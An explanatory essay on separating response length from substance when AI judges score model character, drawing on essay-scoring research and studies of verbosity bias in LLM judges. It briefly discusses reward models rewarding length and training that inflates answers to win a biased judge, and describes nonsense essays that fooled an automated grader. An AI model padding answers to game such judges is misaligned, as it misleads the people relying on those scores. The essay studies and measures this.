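# Separating response length from substance in judged scores of model character

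## What does a judged character score measure, and where does length enter?

Character training is the part of a language model's training that shapes its traits, values and manner rather than its skills. It takes place after the model has learned to predict text from a very large collection, during the later training that turns it into an assistant that answers questions. In *Claude's Character* (2024), Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, names curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness among the traits it aims for. Character training is still new outside AI companies. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues released the first open version in *Open Character Training* (2025) and remarked that academic research had not settled how to train character or how to evaluate it.

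The developer usually begins with a constitution, a written description of the traits and values the model should show. In Anthropic's 2024 recipe, the model writes messages that bear on a trait, such as questions about values, and answers each one several times with the trait descriptions in view. It then ranks its own answers by how well they fit the described character. Anthropic trains a second model on those rankings and uses it to train the first to give answers like the higher-ranked ones. A model therefore judges character during training, before anyone measures the outcome. If its rankings favoured longer answers, the training would teach the model to write longer answers as well as to show the intended traits.

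Two traits matter most in what follows. Reflectiveness is how much an answer examines its own assumptions, weighs considerations and admits doubt. Value-grounding is how closely an answer's conclusion is tied to values the model holds or states. Saying that a model "holds" values need not be a claim about its inner life. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) treats a trait as a consistent pattern of behaviour, and a judge that sees only text can't assess much more than that.

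*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) compares giving a model traits like these with giving it a list of rules. Rules are predictable, and people can easily see when a model breaks one. But they fail in situations nobody foresaw, and a narrow rule may teach the wrong lesson. A model trained to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even where that doesn't serve the person, might learn to put protecting itself ahead of helping. Askell and colleagues mostly prefer good values and judgement, which a model can apply to new cases, though they concede that this sacrifices some predictability, transparency and "evaluability".

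A tester can mark an arithmetic answer against a key, but no such key exists for judging whether an answer weighed the right considerations, or weighed them enough. Reasonable people can apply the same definition to the same answer and disagree. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for ranking models by their fit to a constitution, notes that one person's "kind" may be another person's "fawning". Human readers are also slow and expensive, so researchers often use another language model as the judge.

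### How an AI judge produces a score

An AI judge is a language model that scores or compares other models' answers. To score a trait such as reflectiveness, a researcher gives the judge a question, the model's answer and a definition of the trait, and asks for a number, for example from 1 to 10. The judge replies with a number, often with a few sentences of justification. A program extracts the number from each reply and averages the numbers over many questions to get the model's trait score.

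Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports an audit of about 4,100 sessions per model. In each session, one model probed the model under test, and a separate judge model scored the transcript on several dozen dimensions, each with a maximum score of 10. One dimension, "intellectual depth", comes close to reflectiveness. Its published definition is only "Defaulting to more nuanced styles of reasoning". It doesn't mention length, so a reader can't tell whether three nuanced sentences should score higher than three nuanced paragraphs.

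Anthropic also warns that many of these scores are hard to interpret in absolute terms, because the judge scores every transcript on every dimension, whatever the transcript's subject. The scores are useful mainly for comparing models, and a difference in response length between two models can distort that comparison.

Researchers check their judges against people. *Reflect* (2026), a study of models that reason from written principles, recruited 50 participants and compared the judge's distance from these human raters with the raters' distance from one another. It found the judge reasonably consistent with them on a five-point scale, but called conformance to principles complex and subjective. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026), which hired 162 annotators, a majority of annotators preferred the trained model in 85.3% of comparisons, and the AI judge did in 91.3%. This is decent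 agreement, which rules out a judge that scores at random but not one with a bias toward long answers, since the human raters might share that bias.

### Three formats

Studies of character use three main formats, and length can enter each of them differently.

The simplest kind of judged score is a single number on a scale. *Steering at the Source* (2026), which alters a model's persona by intervening on its internal workings, has a judge rate from 0 to 100 how strongly each answer expresses a trait, and scores coherence separately. Because each quality gets only one number, a reader of the results can't tell whether length affected it.

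A researcher can write stricter instructions for the judge. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person reflections on values into a model's training text, and had a judge score samples of them from 1 to 5 on relevance, specificity, grounding in the constitution, and voice. A reflection that summarised the text without engaging its values could score at most 3 on the affected dimensions. The team revised the judge's prompt about 50 times against human reviews. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from 0.37 to 0.55. They also listed long reflections on harmless text as a recurring fault, which they fixed with a rule asking for one short sentence.

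The reflections they finally used averaged only 53 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the generator they chose had scored about 4.5 out of 5 in the judge's comparison of candidates. Short text can evidently score high on something close to reflectiveness and value-grounding, at least with a judge calibrated for short text. All the reflections were short by design, so we can't tell from this result how that judge would have scored long ones.

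In a paired comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Chang and colleagues have the judge first comment on each answer in light of the constitution, then read both answers with both comments and choose one or declare a tie. They run every pair in both orders and record a tie if the judge reverses its choice. The usual summary is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers one model's answer. The win rate measures how often a model wins, not by how much, so it is sensitive to small, consistent preferences. If most pairs are nearly even on substance and the judge slightly prefers longer answers, the model that writes more would win most pairs, although the same preference might change a score on a ten-point scale by only a few tenths.

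The checklist breaks the trait into criteria that the judge marks as met or not met. In *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning, experts wrote at least 20 weighted criteria for each of 1,000 scenarios, 23,018 in total. One group of criteria covers identifying the relevant moral considerations and underlying assumptions, which is much of what reflectiveness means here. Padding should add little to the score on a well-written checklist, because sentences that make no point don't meet any criteria. But an answer that raises twelve considerations has more chances to score than one that raises four, even if those four decide the case.

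Scores also depend heavily on how the criteria are worded. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) found that some MoReBench criteria combined several considerations or prescribed how an answer had to express a point. Rewriting those criteria to meet the benchmark's own standard of generality raised the mean score by 18.4 points, from 70.9 to 89.3, without any training of the models. Nearly all of the rise came from the rewritten criteria.

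### Padding and elaboration

Essay graders faced the problem of length long before AI judges did. Discussing it clearly requires several distinct terms. The *length effect* is the change in a score that accompanies a change in length, whether or not it is deserved. *Length bias* is the undeserved part, where a score rises or falls because of length that adds nothing relevant to the trait. *Substance* is the content that should count under the trait's definition. *Elaboration* is added text with new relevant content, and *padding* is added text without any.

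Suppose somebody writes to an assistant that a friend is about to leave her job to write full time, that the friend's novel seems weak, and asks whether to tell her. Here is a reply of 72 words:

> Yes, I think so, before she resigns. I put honesty first here because she can still act on it. But I'm assuming your taste is a fair guide to her chances, and it may not be if you dislike the genre. So I'd tell her what didn't work for you, without predicting that she'll fail. If she has savings and knows the odds, I'm much less sure you need to say anything.

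And here is one of 176 words:

> This is a thoughtful question, and it deserves careful reflection. Friendship is one of the most important things in life, and so is honesty. On the one hand, telling a friend the truth can be valuable. On the other hand, it is also important to be supportive. There are many perspectives to consider here, and each of them has its merits. Writing a novel is a big achievement that takes time, effort and dedication, and leaving a job is a big decision that can affect many areas of a person's life. Every friendship is different, and every writer is different too. Communication is key in situations like this one. You may want to choose a quiet moment, speak kindly, and listen to what she has to say. It can also help to think about how you would feel in her place. Ultimately, only you can decide what is right for you and for your friendship. Whatever you choose,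 approaching the matter with care and an open mind will help you to find the best way forward.

The short reply identifies an assumption it depends on (that the questioner's taste predicts the novel's chances), gives a reason to doubt it, and changes its advice accordingly. It also says what would weaken its conclusion. It does well on value-grounding too, because it names honesty as the value behind the advice and explains why honesty comes first in this case. The long reply mentions honesty and support but never weighs them against each other. It offers few of the many perspectives it promises, and it reaches no conclusion that a value could ground. Its advice to choose a quiet moment is sensible, and a judge of tact could fairly credit it, but on reflectiveness the long reply should score well below the short one.

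A judge might disagree, because the long reply is full of reflective language and is two and a half times as long as the shorter one.

The short reply could also be made longer without padding. A sentence pointing out that the friend may be looking for a reason to stay, in which case silence would be unkind, is elaboration because it adds a consideration that could change the advice. A sentence on the importance of friendship would be padding. Whether a sentence is padding also depends on the trait being scored. "I'm sorry, this sounds awkward for both of you" is padding if the judge is scoring reflectiveness, but substance if the judge is scoring warmth.

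### A gain from 5.0 to 7.0

These distinctions are seldom easy to apply to real results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model beat three earlier ones on most of the character traits in its audit. It also reports that the model's answers are longer and more detailed than is desirable in some harm-reduction contexts. Anthropic doesn't connect the two findings, and they come from different tests, so they can't show whether length raised the trait scores.

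In a hypothetical example, a base model (the model before character training) averages 5.0 out of 10 for reflectiveness, with answers averaging 200 words. After character training, its average score rises by 2.0 points to 7.0, and its average answer length doubles to 400 words. The questions, judge and trait definition are the same both times.

The gain has three possible explanations. The judge may be rewarding length, with the extra 200 words adding no reflection. The extra words may instead add real reflection, such as a doubt or a competing consideration that the shorter answers left out, which would justify the higher score. Or both may be true, with length accounting for part of the 2.0-point gain and reflection for the rest.

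We could test these readings by padding the base model's answers to 400 words, with sentences like those in the long reply above, and having the same judge score them again. The padded answers should score about 7.0 if the judge rewards length alone, and stay near 5.0 if it responds only to substance. If they scored 5.8, for example, length bias would account for 0.8 of the two-point gap, leaving 1.2 points for real reflection. We can't tell which case holds from the two published averages, because they would be 5.0 and 7.0 in all three.

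A developer's next step should depend on which reading is correct. If the gain comes entirely from length bias, users have twice as much to read without any benefit, and further training against the same judge would probably make the answers even longer. If it comes entirely from elaboration, cutting the answers back to 200 words could remove the reflection that the training was meant to produce.

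## What did essay scoring find about length?

Testing organisations have far more data on this ambiguity than anyone has for model character. Most large writing tests give each essay a holistic score, a single grade for overall quality. Researchers agree that longer essays usually score higher, but they disagree about how strong the link is and whether the longer essays deserve their higher scores.

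Much of the public argument concerned the SAT, the American college admission test, which added a 25-minute handwritten essay in March 2005. Two trained raters each gave an essay up to 6 points, and these were added to give a score from 2 to 12. Kobrin, Deng and Shaw, in *Does Quantity Equal Quality?*, analysed 2,820 essays from the first three sittings and found a correlation of 0.62 between word count and score, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The square of the correlation gives the share of the variance, or spread, in scores that word count accounts for, which was 39%. The average essay had 290 words, and an essay 100 words longer scored about 1.3 points higher.

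That was an ordinary result. In the earlier studies that Kobrin and colleagues review, the correlation averages in the .60s. Donald Powers reviewed the question for the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the organisation behind several large American tests, in a paper called *Wordiness* (2005). Most of the correlations he collected lay between 0.50 and 0.70, according to Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*

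Les Perelman, who taught writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had made a much stronger claim in 2005. He told a reporter that anyone who graded SAT essays by length without reading them would be "right over 90 percent of the time". He had looked at only a small number of scored essays used to train raters. Such samples normally show the clearest examples of each grade, so they probably contain few short good essays or long bad ones. In the larger sample, predictions from length alone would typically be off by about 1.4 points. Kobrin and colleagues also mention a 220-word essay that scored 11 and a 329-word essay that scored 12, but these show only that there are exceptions.

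Some students believed that an essay should reach the second page of the answer sheet to look long. In the same data, essays that did so averaged 7.4, against 5.3 for those that didn't. After adjustment for word count, the averages were still 7.2 and 6.5. At equal word counts, an essay mostly reaches the second page through larger handwriting or wider spacing, neither of which improves an argument. If the adjustment is right, the remaining 0.7 points look like length bias with almost no contribution from substance. But the adjustment assumes a linear relation between word count and score, and the 16% of essays that stayed on one page may have been unusual in other ways.

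### The effect of the time limit

Kobrin and colleagues defended the test by arguing that a writer needs a certain length to develop a point of view, and that SAT raters are supposed to reward this development. By that argument, longer essays deserve at least part of their higher scores because they contain more elaboration.

Perelman, in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, argued that length doesn't matter about equally wherever people write arguments, which makes the defence harder to accept. He compared College Board reports, a study by Milo Beckman and results from his own assessments at MIT by how much time students had. Length accounted for 40 to 60% of the variance in scores for essays written in 25 minutes (correlations of roughly 0.63 to 0.77), about 20% for those written in one hour (0.45), and 10% or less for those written in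 72 hours (0.32 at most). He also cited a 1990 study of untimed psychology essays with a 1,250-word limit, in which length accounted for 1.7% of the variance.

A short time limit would naturally have this effect. Students writing the SAT essay average fewer than 12 words a minute, including the time to think, on a topic they have just seen. A student who quickly finds a position and two examples will fill the page, while one who needs ten minutes to find a position will hand in half an essay. The word count, and to a large extent the score, then reflect how far each student got. Given three days, both can finish, so length becomes a choice, and a careful writer may use the extra time to cut.

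A separate study supports one part of this explanation. In *Effects of Applying Different Time Limits to a Proposed GRE Writing Test*, Powers and Fowles (1996) had about 300 prospective graduate students write one essay in 40 minutes and another in 60. The students scored significantly better with 60 minutes, so even a 40-minute limit had lowered their scores.

The neat decline across time limits is weaker evidence than it looks, because the students, topics and raters also differed between the tests. Students with more time often know the subject in advance, which Perelman counts as a reason why length matters less. Longer assignments usually have a required length too. If nearly everyone writes about 1,200 words, length hardly varies, so it can't explain much of the difference in scores. The 1.7% figure may be due as much to the word limit as to the lack of a time limit. Still, the large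 correlations in the SAT debate clearly come from a particular kind of task, in which people write quickly, without preparation, and to no set length.

### Do better writers simply write more?

The best argument for defending essay scores also rests on time pressure. A fluent writer produces more good sentences in 25 minutes than a weak one, so quality and length rise together even if the rater never notices length. Kundu and Barbosa (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?*, argue that the simplest explanation is that better students get more done in the allotted time, and that length itself has no real bearing on the score. McNamara, Crossley and colleagues (2015), in *A hierarchical classification approach to automated essay scoring*, add that fluent writers finish a draft early and can spend the remaining minutes on its content and structure, so their scoring program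 first divides essays into short and long, then checks for different features in each group.

Fluency doesn't seem to fully explain why longer essays score higher. Fleckenstein and colleagues studied 2,389 essays by German and Swiss secondary students, who had 30 minutes to write in English. They measured each student's English through school grades, reading and listening tests, and a questionnaire about confidence in writing. More proficient students tended to write longer essays, but the correlation was only 0.36. Proficiency and some background variables accounted for 38% of the variance in scores, and adding length raised that to 62%.

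Length therefore added 24 percentage points of information that the proficiency measures had missed. This is weaker evidence against the simple version of the fluency argument than it seems, because none of the measures tested writing directly. The argument is about speed of composition, and a student who reads English well may still compose slowly. The 24 points could therefore reflect length bias, unmeasured writing skill, or both.

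The same team also ran an experiment, which should give better evidence. They chose 45 of the essays so that short, medium and long ones had equal scores from professional raters, and asked 84 trainee teachers to grade nine each. On a scale from 0 to 5, the trainees gave the short essays an average of 3.11 and the long ones 2.70. Most of the difference came from weak essays, where short ones averaged 2.33 and long ones 1.49.

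The trainees graded short essays higher than long ones that the professionals had scored the same. This could mean that the trainees penalised length or that the professionals over-rewarded it, because the experiment held quality constant only according to the professionals. Suppose the professionals had been adding half a point to long essays for their length. If a short essay and a long essay both got a 3 from them, the short one must have been better in other respects. An unbiased reader would then grade it higher, as the trainees did.

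Fleckenstein and colleagues think it implausible that beginners would be less biased than highly trained raters, and would rather treat the professionals' preference for length as partly a sound rule of thumb. This argument relies rather heavily on the raters' expertise. They themselves mention two studies in which experienced raters' scores followed length slightly more closely than novices' scores did. Training may teach raters to recognise developed arguments, or that long essays usually get high marks.

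Kobrin and colleagues proposed an experiment that would settle the matter. Raters would score, in the usual way, essays written on the same topic with the same examples and differing only in length.

### Six traits and one word count

A holistic score mixes many qualities, so scoring each one separately might seem safer. Vocabulary and spelling scores, for instance, shouldn't depend much on how many words a student wrote.

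In *Analytic Scoring of TOEFL® CBT Essays*, Lee, Gentile and Kantor (2008) studied 930 essays from the TOEFL, a test of English for foreign applicants to universities. Writers had 30 minutes to answer one of two questions, and each question accounted for half of the essays. Raters scored six traits: development, organization, vocabulary, sentence variety, grammar and usage, and mechanics (spelling and punctuation). Each essay also had an overall score from the original test.

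The six trait scores were very similar. On the first question, the correlations between pairs of traits ranged from 0.66 to 0.88. This can't be mainly because raters who liked an essay marked it up on every trait. For most of the essays, one group of raters scored development and organization while another scored the four language traits, and development and vocabulary still correlated at 0.85. Both groups were responding to something in common, and essay length was a good candidate because word count correlated with the overall score at 0.89 and with the trait scores at 0.60 to 0.88.

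A partial correlation estimates how closely two scores go together among essays of the same length. Call the ordinary correlation between the two traits *a*, the first trait's correlation with length *b*, and the second trait's correlation with length *c*. Then:

partial correlation = (*a* − *b* × *c*) / √((1 − *b*²) × (1 − *c*²))

The product *b* × *c* is the correlation that the traits would show if they had nothing in common except length, and the numerator subtracts it. The denominator rescales the result to the variation that remains in each trait once length is gone. For development and organization on the first question, *a* is 0.84, *b* is 0.88 and *c* is 0.80:

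(0.84 − 0.88 × 0.80) / √((1 − 0.88²) × (1 − 0.80²)) = 0.136 / 0.285 = 0.48

Length alone would produce a correlation of 0.70 between these traits, compared with the 0.84 observed. Lee and colleagues report a partial correlation of 0.39 rather than 0.48 because they also removed the effect of squared length, which allows for a curved relation. Their results for each trait on the first question were as follows.

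| Trait | Correlation with length | Correlation with overall score | The same, with length removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| Organization | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Vocabulary | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Sentence variety | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| Grammar and usage | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| Mechanics | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.40 |

Adjusting for length lowered development's correlation with the overall score the most, from one of the highest to tied for the lowest. Among essays of equal length, raters' overall scores correlated more strongly with vocabulary and grammar than with how well the writer developed an idea, although development sounds much closer to the point of an essay. Lee and colleagues conclude that the high correlations among all these scores were largely due to length.

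The study's design exaggerates that conclusion. Raters were told to give any essay under about 90 words the lowest mark on all six traits, because such essays offered too little to judge. This rule ties every trait to length at the bottom of the scale. The researchers also chose more than half of the essays to cover the full range of scores, and a wider range of quality and length raises correlations. This is probably one reason why length correlates with the overall score at 0.89 here but only 0.62 on the SAT.

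The low figures in the last column also need some caution. Length accounts for 77% of the variance in the development scores (0.88 squared), and the study's reliability figures imply that disagreement between raters accounts for roughly another 12%. About half of what remains after removing length is therefore noise, which limits how strongly it can correlate with anything. The formula also removes whatever goes along with length, so if better writers use more words because they develop their ideas further, it subtracts some of that better development too.

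The separate scores were still useful, because between 11 and 13% of the writers had clearly uneven profiles. One group wrote essays averaging 371 words that did well on nearly every measure, though their mechanics were below average. Those essays averaged 5.2 out of 6 overall. Another group's essays had good mechanics but averaged only 131 words, and they got 2.8 overall.

Other studies disagree about how closely even spelling scores follow length. Kundu and Barbosa found that in 1,783 opinion essays by American eighth-graders, human scores for "conventions" (spelling, punctuation and grammar) correlated with length at 0.63, almost as strongly as scores for ideas and content (0.68). Overall human scores even rose slightly with the number of misspellings, presumably because longer essays have room for more of them. A German study of primary school writing, cited by Fleckenstein and colleagues,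 found a correlation of 0.62 between length and overall quality, but only 0.09 between length and correctness of language. Raters can evidently score a trait without also scoring length, but giving the trait its own name and scale doesn't guarantee that they will.

### Machines that counted words

The designers of the first essay-grading programs, in the 1960s, openly measured substitutes for quality. Ellis Page, who built the first system, distinguished in 1966 between a "trin", the intrinsic quality of interest, and a "prox", something countable that approximates it. For example, a computer of the time couldn't recognise good diction, a trin, but it could count the words in an essay that weren't on a list of common ones. Later systems combined many such proxies, weighted to match human raters' scores as closely as possible. If human scores rise with length, the scores from a system built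 this way will too.

In the TOEFL data from *Beyond Essay Length* (Chodorow and Burstein, 2004), word count and its square explained 53% of the variance in human scores, as Fleckenstein and colleagues report. Chodorow and Burstein tested whether e-rater, the scoring program from ETS, could predict human scores better than length alone. The 1999 version added little to what length already predicted. A 2001 version did significantly better and depended less on length, because it relied more on topical content and on the complexity and variety of vocabulary. Comparison with plain word count is a good test for any scoring system, because a system can agree very well with human raters while adding little to what length predicts.

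Later versions of e-rater still tracked length closely, through features whose names suggest something else. In the version Perelman describes, "organization" is essentially the number of discourse elements in the essay, usually paragraphs, and "development" is their average length in words. Multiplying the two gives roughly the essay's word count. Two ETS researchers, Attali and Powers, found that they could replace both features with word count.

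According to the review in Barkaoui and Woodworth (2023), *An exploratory study of the construct measured by automated writing scores*, length accounted for about 60% of the variance in e-rater's scores in one study, and for 85% in a study of a rival system, IntelliMetric. The review also reports that some systems now control for length statistically.

Perelman set out to show how little besides length an essay needs to score well with such a program. In 2014 he and three undergraduates built the BABEL Generator, which takes up to three keywords and produces grammatical-looking nonsense full of rare words, such as "The reprimand should, in any case, be rapacious, abhorrent, and enthusiastic." In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman (2020) describes submitting 38 of its essays to a practice website for the GRE, the American test for graduate school applicants, where e-rater scored them.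 All got at least 4 out of 6, and 16 got a 6. Of those 16, 14 had between 950 and 999 words, just under the site's 1,000-word limit. He had reached that length by generating two essays from the same keywords and shuffling their paragraphs together.

The nonsense essays were all padding, and they show that e-rater could give a top score to an essay with no meaning. They are weaker evidence about length alone, because they also contained the rare, long words that e-rater rewarded, and Perelman doesn't give the lengths of the 22 essays that missed the top score. A better test would have compared nonsense essays of 300, 600 and 900 words with the vocabulary held fixed.

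ETS researchers responded in 2018 with a filter that flags BABEL essays. Perelman replied that the filter was unnecessary, since no student could run the generator in an exam room. Students can, however, memorise unusual words and inflate their prose, and test preparation companies teach them to. He also pointed out that the newer e-rater, ignoring the flag, still gave the nonsense moderate to high scores. Essays on two GRE-like tasks received mostly 3s and 4s, and about three-quarters of 20,000 essays on another task received 5s. He seems to be right on this point, because the filter detects essays from one generator, while the underlying scoring still rewards the features that the generator exploited.

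Human test-takers had already used a milder form of padding. In *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy*, Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues (2013) studied "shell language" in GRE essays, meaning stock phrases that frame an argument without supplying any of its content. Most of the 176-word reply about the friend's novel would count as shell language.

### Language models as essay graders

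Language models can read an essay in a way that e-rater couldn't, and a prompt can give them a human rater's rubric. Two studies compare how closely their scores follow length. Kundu and Barbosa used two sets of American school essays from the ASAP collection, one of opinion pieces about computers and one of stories about patience. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, used ASAP 2.0, which has a single overall score, and two collections of essays by English learners, DREsS and ELLIPSE, which have separate trait scores. These are the correlations between word count and score.

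| Essays | Human raters | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| ASAP, computers | 0.74 and 0.75 | Llama 0.66, ChatGPT-3.5 0.20 |
| ASAP, patience | 0.62 and 0.63 | Llama 0.45, ChatGPT-3.5 0.00 |
| ASAP 2.0 | 0.71 | Llama-3.1-70B 0.47 |
| DREsS | 0.37 | Llama-3.1-70B 0.39 |
| ELLIPSE | 0.18 | Llama-3.1-70B 0.33 |

On the first three sets, the models' scores correlate less with length than human scores do. Kucia and colleagues attribute the gap on ASAP 2.0 to the model following the rubric more strictly and avoiding the human tendency to confuse length with quality. Random noise could also explain the gap. If a model's score were the human score plus random noise, its correlation with length would equal the human correlation with length multiplied by the model's correlation with the human scores. On ASAP 2.0, the model's agreement with humans was 0.60 at best. If we treat that figure as a correlation,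 noise alone would reduce the human correlation with length of 0.71 to about 0.43, close to the model's observed 0.47. The model may therefore have been less accurate than the human raters but just as influenced by length.

The same reasoning explains why ChatGPT-3.5's scores correlated only weakly with length. They agreed little with the human raters' scores. On the essays about computers, the correlation with the first human rater's scores was only 0.23, which predicts a correlation with length of 0.74 × 0.23 = 0.17, close to the observed 0.20.

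Llama's scores correlated with the first rater's at 0.59 and with length at 0.66. If Llama's scores had differed from the first rater's only by noise, their correlation with length would have been about 0.44. Among essays that the first rater scored alike, the partial correlation between Llama's scores and length was about 0.41. The same calculation for the second human rater gives about 0.47, so by this measure Llama treated length much as another human rater would. A single rater's grade is an imperfect measure of quality, so length is still related to quality among essays with equal grades, and both Llama's and the second rater's scores could reflect that.

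The two collections of essays by learners of English show a different pattern. On DREsS, the model's scores follow length about as closely as the human scores do, even though the model agrees with the humans only moderately, so noise can't be the only difference between the model's scores and the human ones. On ELLIPSE, human scores barely depend on length, and the model's correlation with length is nearly twice as high. Five of ELLIPSE's six traits concern language, such as grammar and vocabulary, and the model agreed poorly with the human raters on most of them. All of these models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, and Kucia and colleagues left out closed commercial models, so the exact numbers may not hold for newer graders.

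## How much does length move AI judges?

Zheng and colleagues popularised AI judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), where they also reported that the judges tended to prefer longer answers regardless of quality. In the same year, Saito and colleagues found a preference for longer answers in both human annotators and language models, in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*. The models of 2023 are obsolete as judges, and measurements from 2025 and 2026 differ on how much length affects scores and even on whether it raises or lowers them.

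### Two ways length can raise a score

AI judges may have picked up a general preference for fuller answers from people. Developers usually train an assistant partly on people's choices between pairs of answers. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict those choices and guides the training, much as in Anthropic's character training. If people preferred longer answers, the reward model would learn to score longer answers higher. *Penalizing Length* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that this happens. It cites Singhal and colleagues (2024), who found that a reward based on length alone reproduced much of the improvement from such training.

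That evidence is about reward models. An AI judge is usually an ordinary assistant that has gone through this training, so it may well give high scores to the kind of answer it learned to write, though this is an inference.

Checklist scoring can reward length without any such preference. Suppose each relevant consideration in an answer has the same chance *p* of satisfying a given rubric criterion, independently of the others. The chance that an answer with *k* considerations meets the criterion is then:

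chance of meeting the criterion = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p* is 0.1, an answer with four considerations should meet about 34% of the criteria, one with twelve about 72%, and one with twenty about 88%, so each added consideration helps less than the one before. Real considerations overlap, so the actual gains would be smaller.

A judge with a learned preference for fuller answers would reward padding as well as elaboration, whereas a judge that applied a checklist carefully would reward only elaboration. A careless checklist judge could reward some padding too. If it had a 1% chance of mistaking each sentence of padding for one that satisfies a criterion, 20 such sentences would give the answer an 18% chance of unearned credit.

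### Do AI judges favour length more than people do?

*MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured the preference for longer replies in people and AI judges. The models being judged hold spoken conversations, so length here means seconds of speech. Each judge heard two replies and chose the better one. People chose the longer reply in 56.5% of comparisons and the shorter in 43.5%, a gap of 12.9 points before rounding. The gap was 17.3 points for the AI judge Qwen-Omni-Turbo, 14.2 for GPT-4o Realtime and 4.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

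Du and colleagues' figures don't really support their conclusion that AI judges overvalue length substantially more than people do. The 17.3-point gap comes from one of three judges, and its difference from the human gap could easily be chance. That judge, Qwen-Omni-Turbo, chose the longer reply 58.6% of the time, which is within the 95% confidence interval for people (53.6 to 59.3%). The only clear difference is that Gemini 2.5 Pro, the AI judge that agreed with the human listeners most often, favoured longer replies less than they did.

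These gaps measure the length effect, part of which may be deserved. Very short replies generally did badly, presumably because they left out something the listener needed, but once replies were long enough, extra speech brought little improvement. The checklist formula predicts roughly this curve, but so would many other explanations.

A better comparison would use human and AI scores for the same answers. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected such scores to find out whether judges favour their own writing, and examined length as a side check. Nine models answered 596 prompts, which gave 5,364 answers. Three trained people scored each answer on six qualities, including helpfulness, completeness and conciseness, and the same nine models scored them as judges. In simplified form, the check fits this equation to the judges' scores:

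judge's score = *a* + *b* × human score + *c* × length + error

Without the human score in the equation, *c* is positive, meaning that the AI judges gave longer answers higher scores. This held for each quality separately, even conciseness, which the scoring guidelines defined as staying focused on the input without irrelevant content. Adding the human score to the equation brings *c* close to zero.

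The AI judges therefore rewarded length about as much as the people did, but this doesn't tell us whether either group should have. Suppose both groups add half a point to long answers for padding. The human score already includes that undeserved half point, so the equation would show no additional effect of length. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes people and judges share such preferences.

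This result also differs from the one for school essays, where Llama's scores had a partial correlation of about 0.41 with length among essays that one human rater had scored alike. The average of three ratings measures quality better than a single grade, which may explain some of the difference. The raters in *Play Favorites* were also fairly consistent, and all three agreed 81% of the time. Corrected for chance, their agreement averaged only 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but such corrections are unreliable when most scores are alike. Most of the AI judges' average scores were also close to the maximum, which leaves little variation for length to explain. The researchers had removed overly subjective prompts, so the study provides little evidence about questions on which reasonable people disagree.

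### Which early findings still hold?

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five models between April and June 2025 for several biases that earlier studies had reported. It used pairs of answers whose correct verdict was known in advance, so it did not need human raters, who may share the bias, as the standard.

The early claim that failed to hold up was about answer order. When the two answers were identical, none of the five judges favoured either position by more than 4 points. The test for length used 50 pairs, each with a base answer and an expanded version, which averaged 64 and 178 words. The expansion was supposed to add detail without new facts, so it was mostly padding, and an unbiased judge should have declared a tie. The table shows how much more often each judge chose the longer version than the shorter one, in percentage points, under three prompts. This is the same measure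 as the gap in *MTalk-Bench*.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Reasoning and rubric, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +44 | +46 | +56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +40 | +40 | +32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +24 | +32 | +36 |
| GPT-4o | −4 | +26 | +28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −12 | +6 | +14 |

The preference for length therefore still holds, at least for Llama and the Gemini models. Soumik describes Claude Sonnet 4 as preferring concise answers, but 50 pairs are too few to show this. The margin of error on each figure can be as large as 28 points, so Claude's −12 is compatible with no preference, and even Gemini Flash's +24 is borderline. All five models are also well behind the best ones of late 2026.

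The judges recognised missing content, even though some of them also gave credit for padding. In another 25 pairs, Soumik compared a complete answer with a version cut to about 40% of its length, and the judges chose the complete one 88 to 100% of the time.

The change between prompts is perhaps more worrying. Asking for step-by-step reasoning and rubric scores is a common way to make a judge more careful, but it increased the preference for longer answers in four of the five judges. The rubric's criteria included completeness and reasoning depth, which might lead a judge to credit length. But GPT-4o's preference shifted almost as much when it was asked only to reason, so the rubric can't be the whole explanation.

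The same four judges also agreed with human raters more often under the combined prompt, on a separate set of 400 comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4's agreement rose from 58.0% to 69.5%, though GPT-4o's barely changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only judge whose preference for length fell, and its agreement with human raters also fell, by half a point. Five judges are too few to establish a pattern, but we would expect these results if the human raters also preferred longer answers. In that case, a developer who chooses the judge prompt that best matches human choices could also be choosing a stronger length bias.

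Some of the apparent length effect in other studies may be due to formatting. Soumik gave the judges identical content as plain prose and with headings, lists and bold type. Four of the five preferred the formatted version by 40 to 76 points, and GPT-4o preferred it by 10. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose the formatted version only 57% of the time, compared with 73 to 97% for those four judges. Longer answers often contain more headings and lists, so a preference for formatting would look like a preference for length in a study that records only word counts. The formatting preference was much weaker for creative writing than for technical questions, which suggests that it might also be weaker for personal advice.

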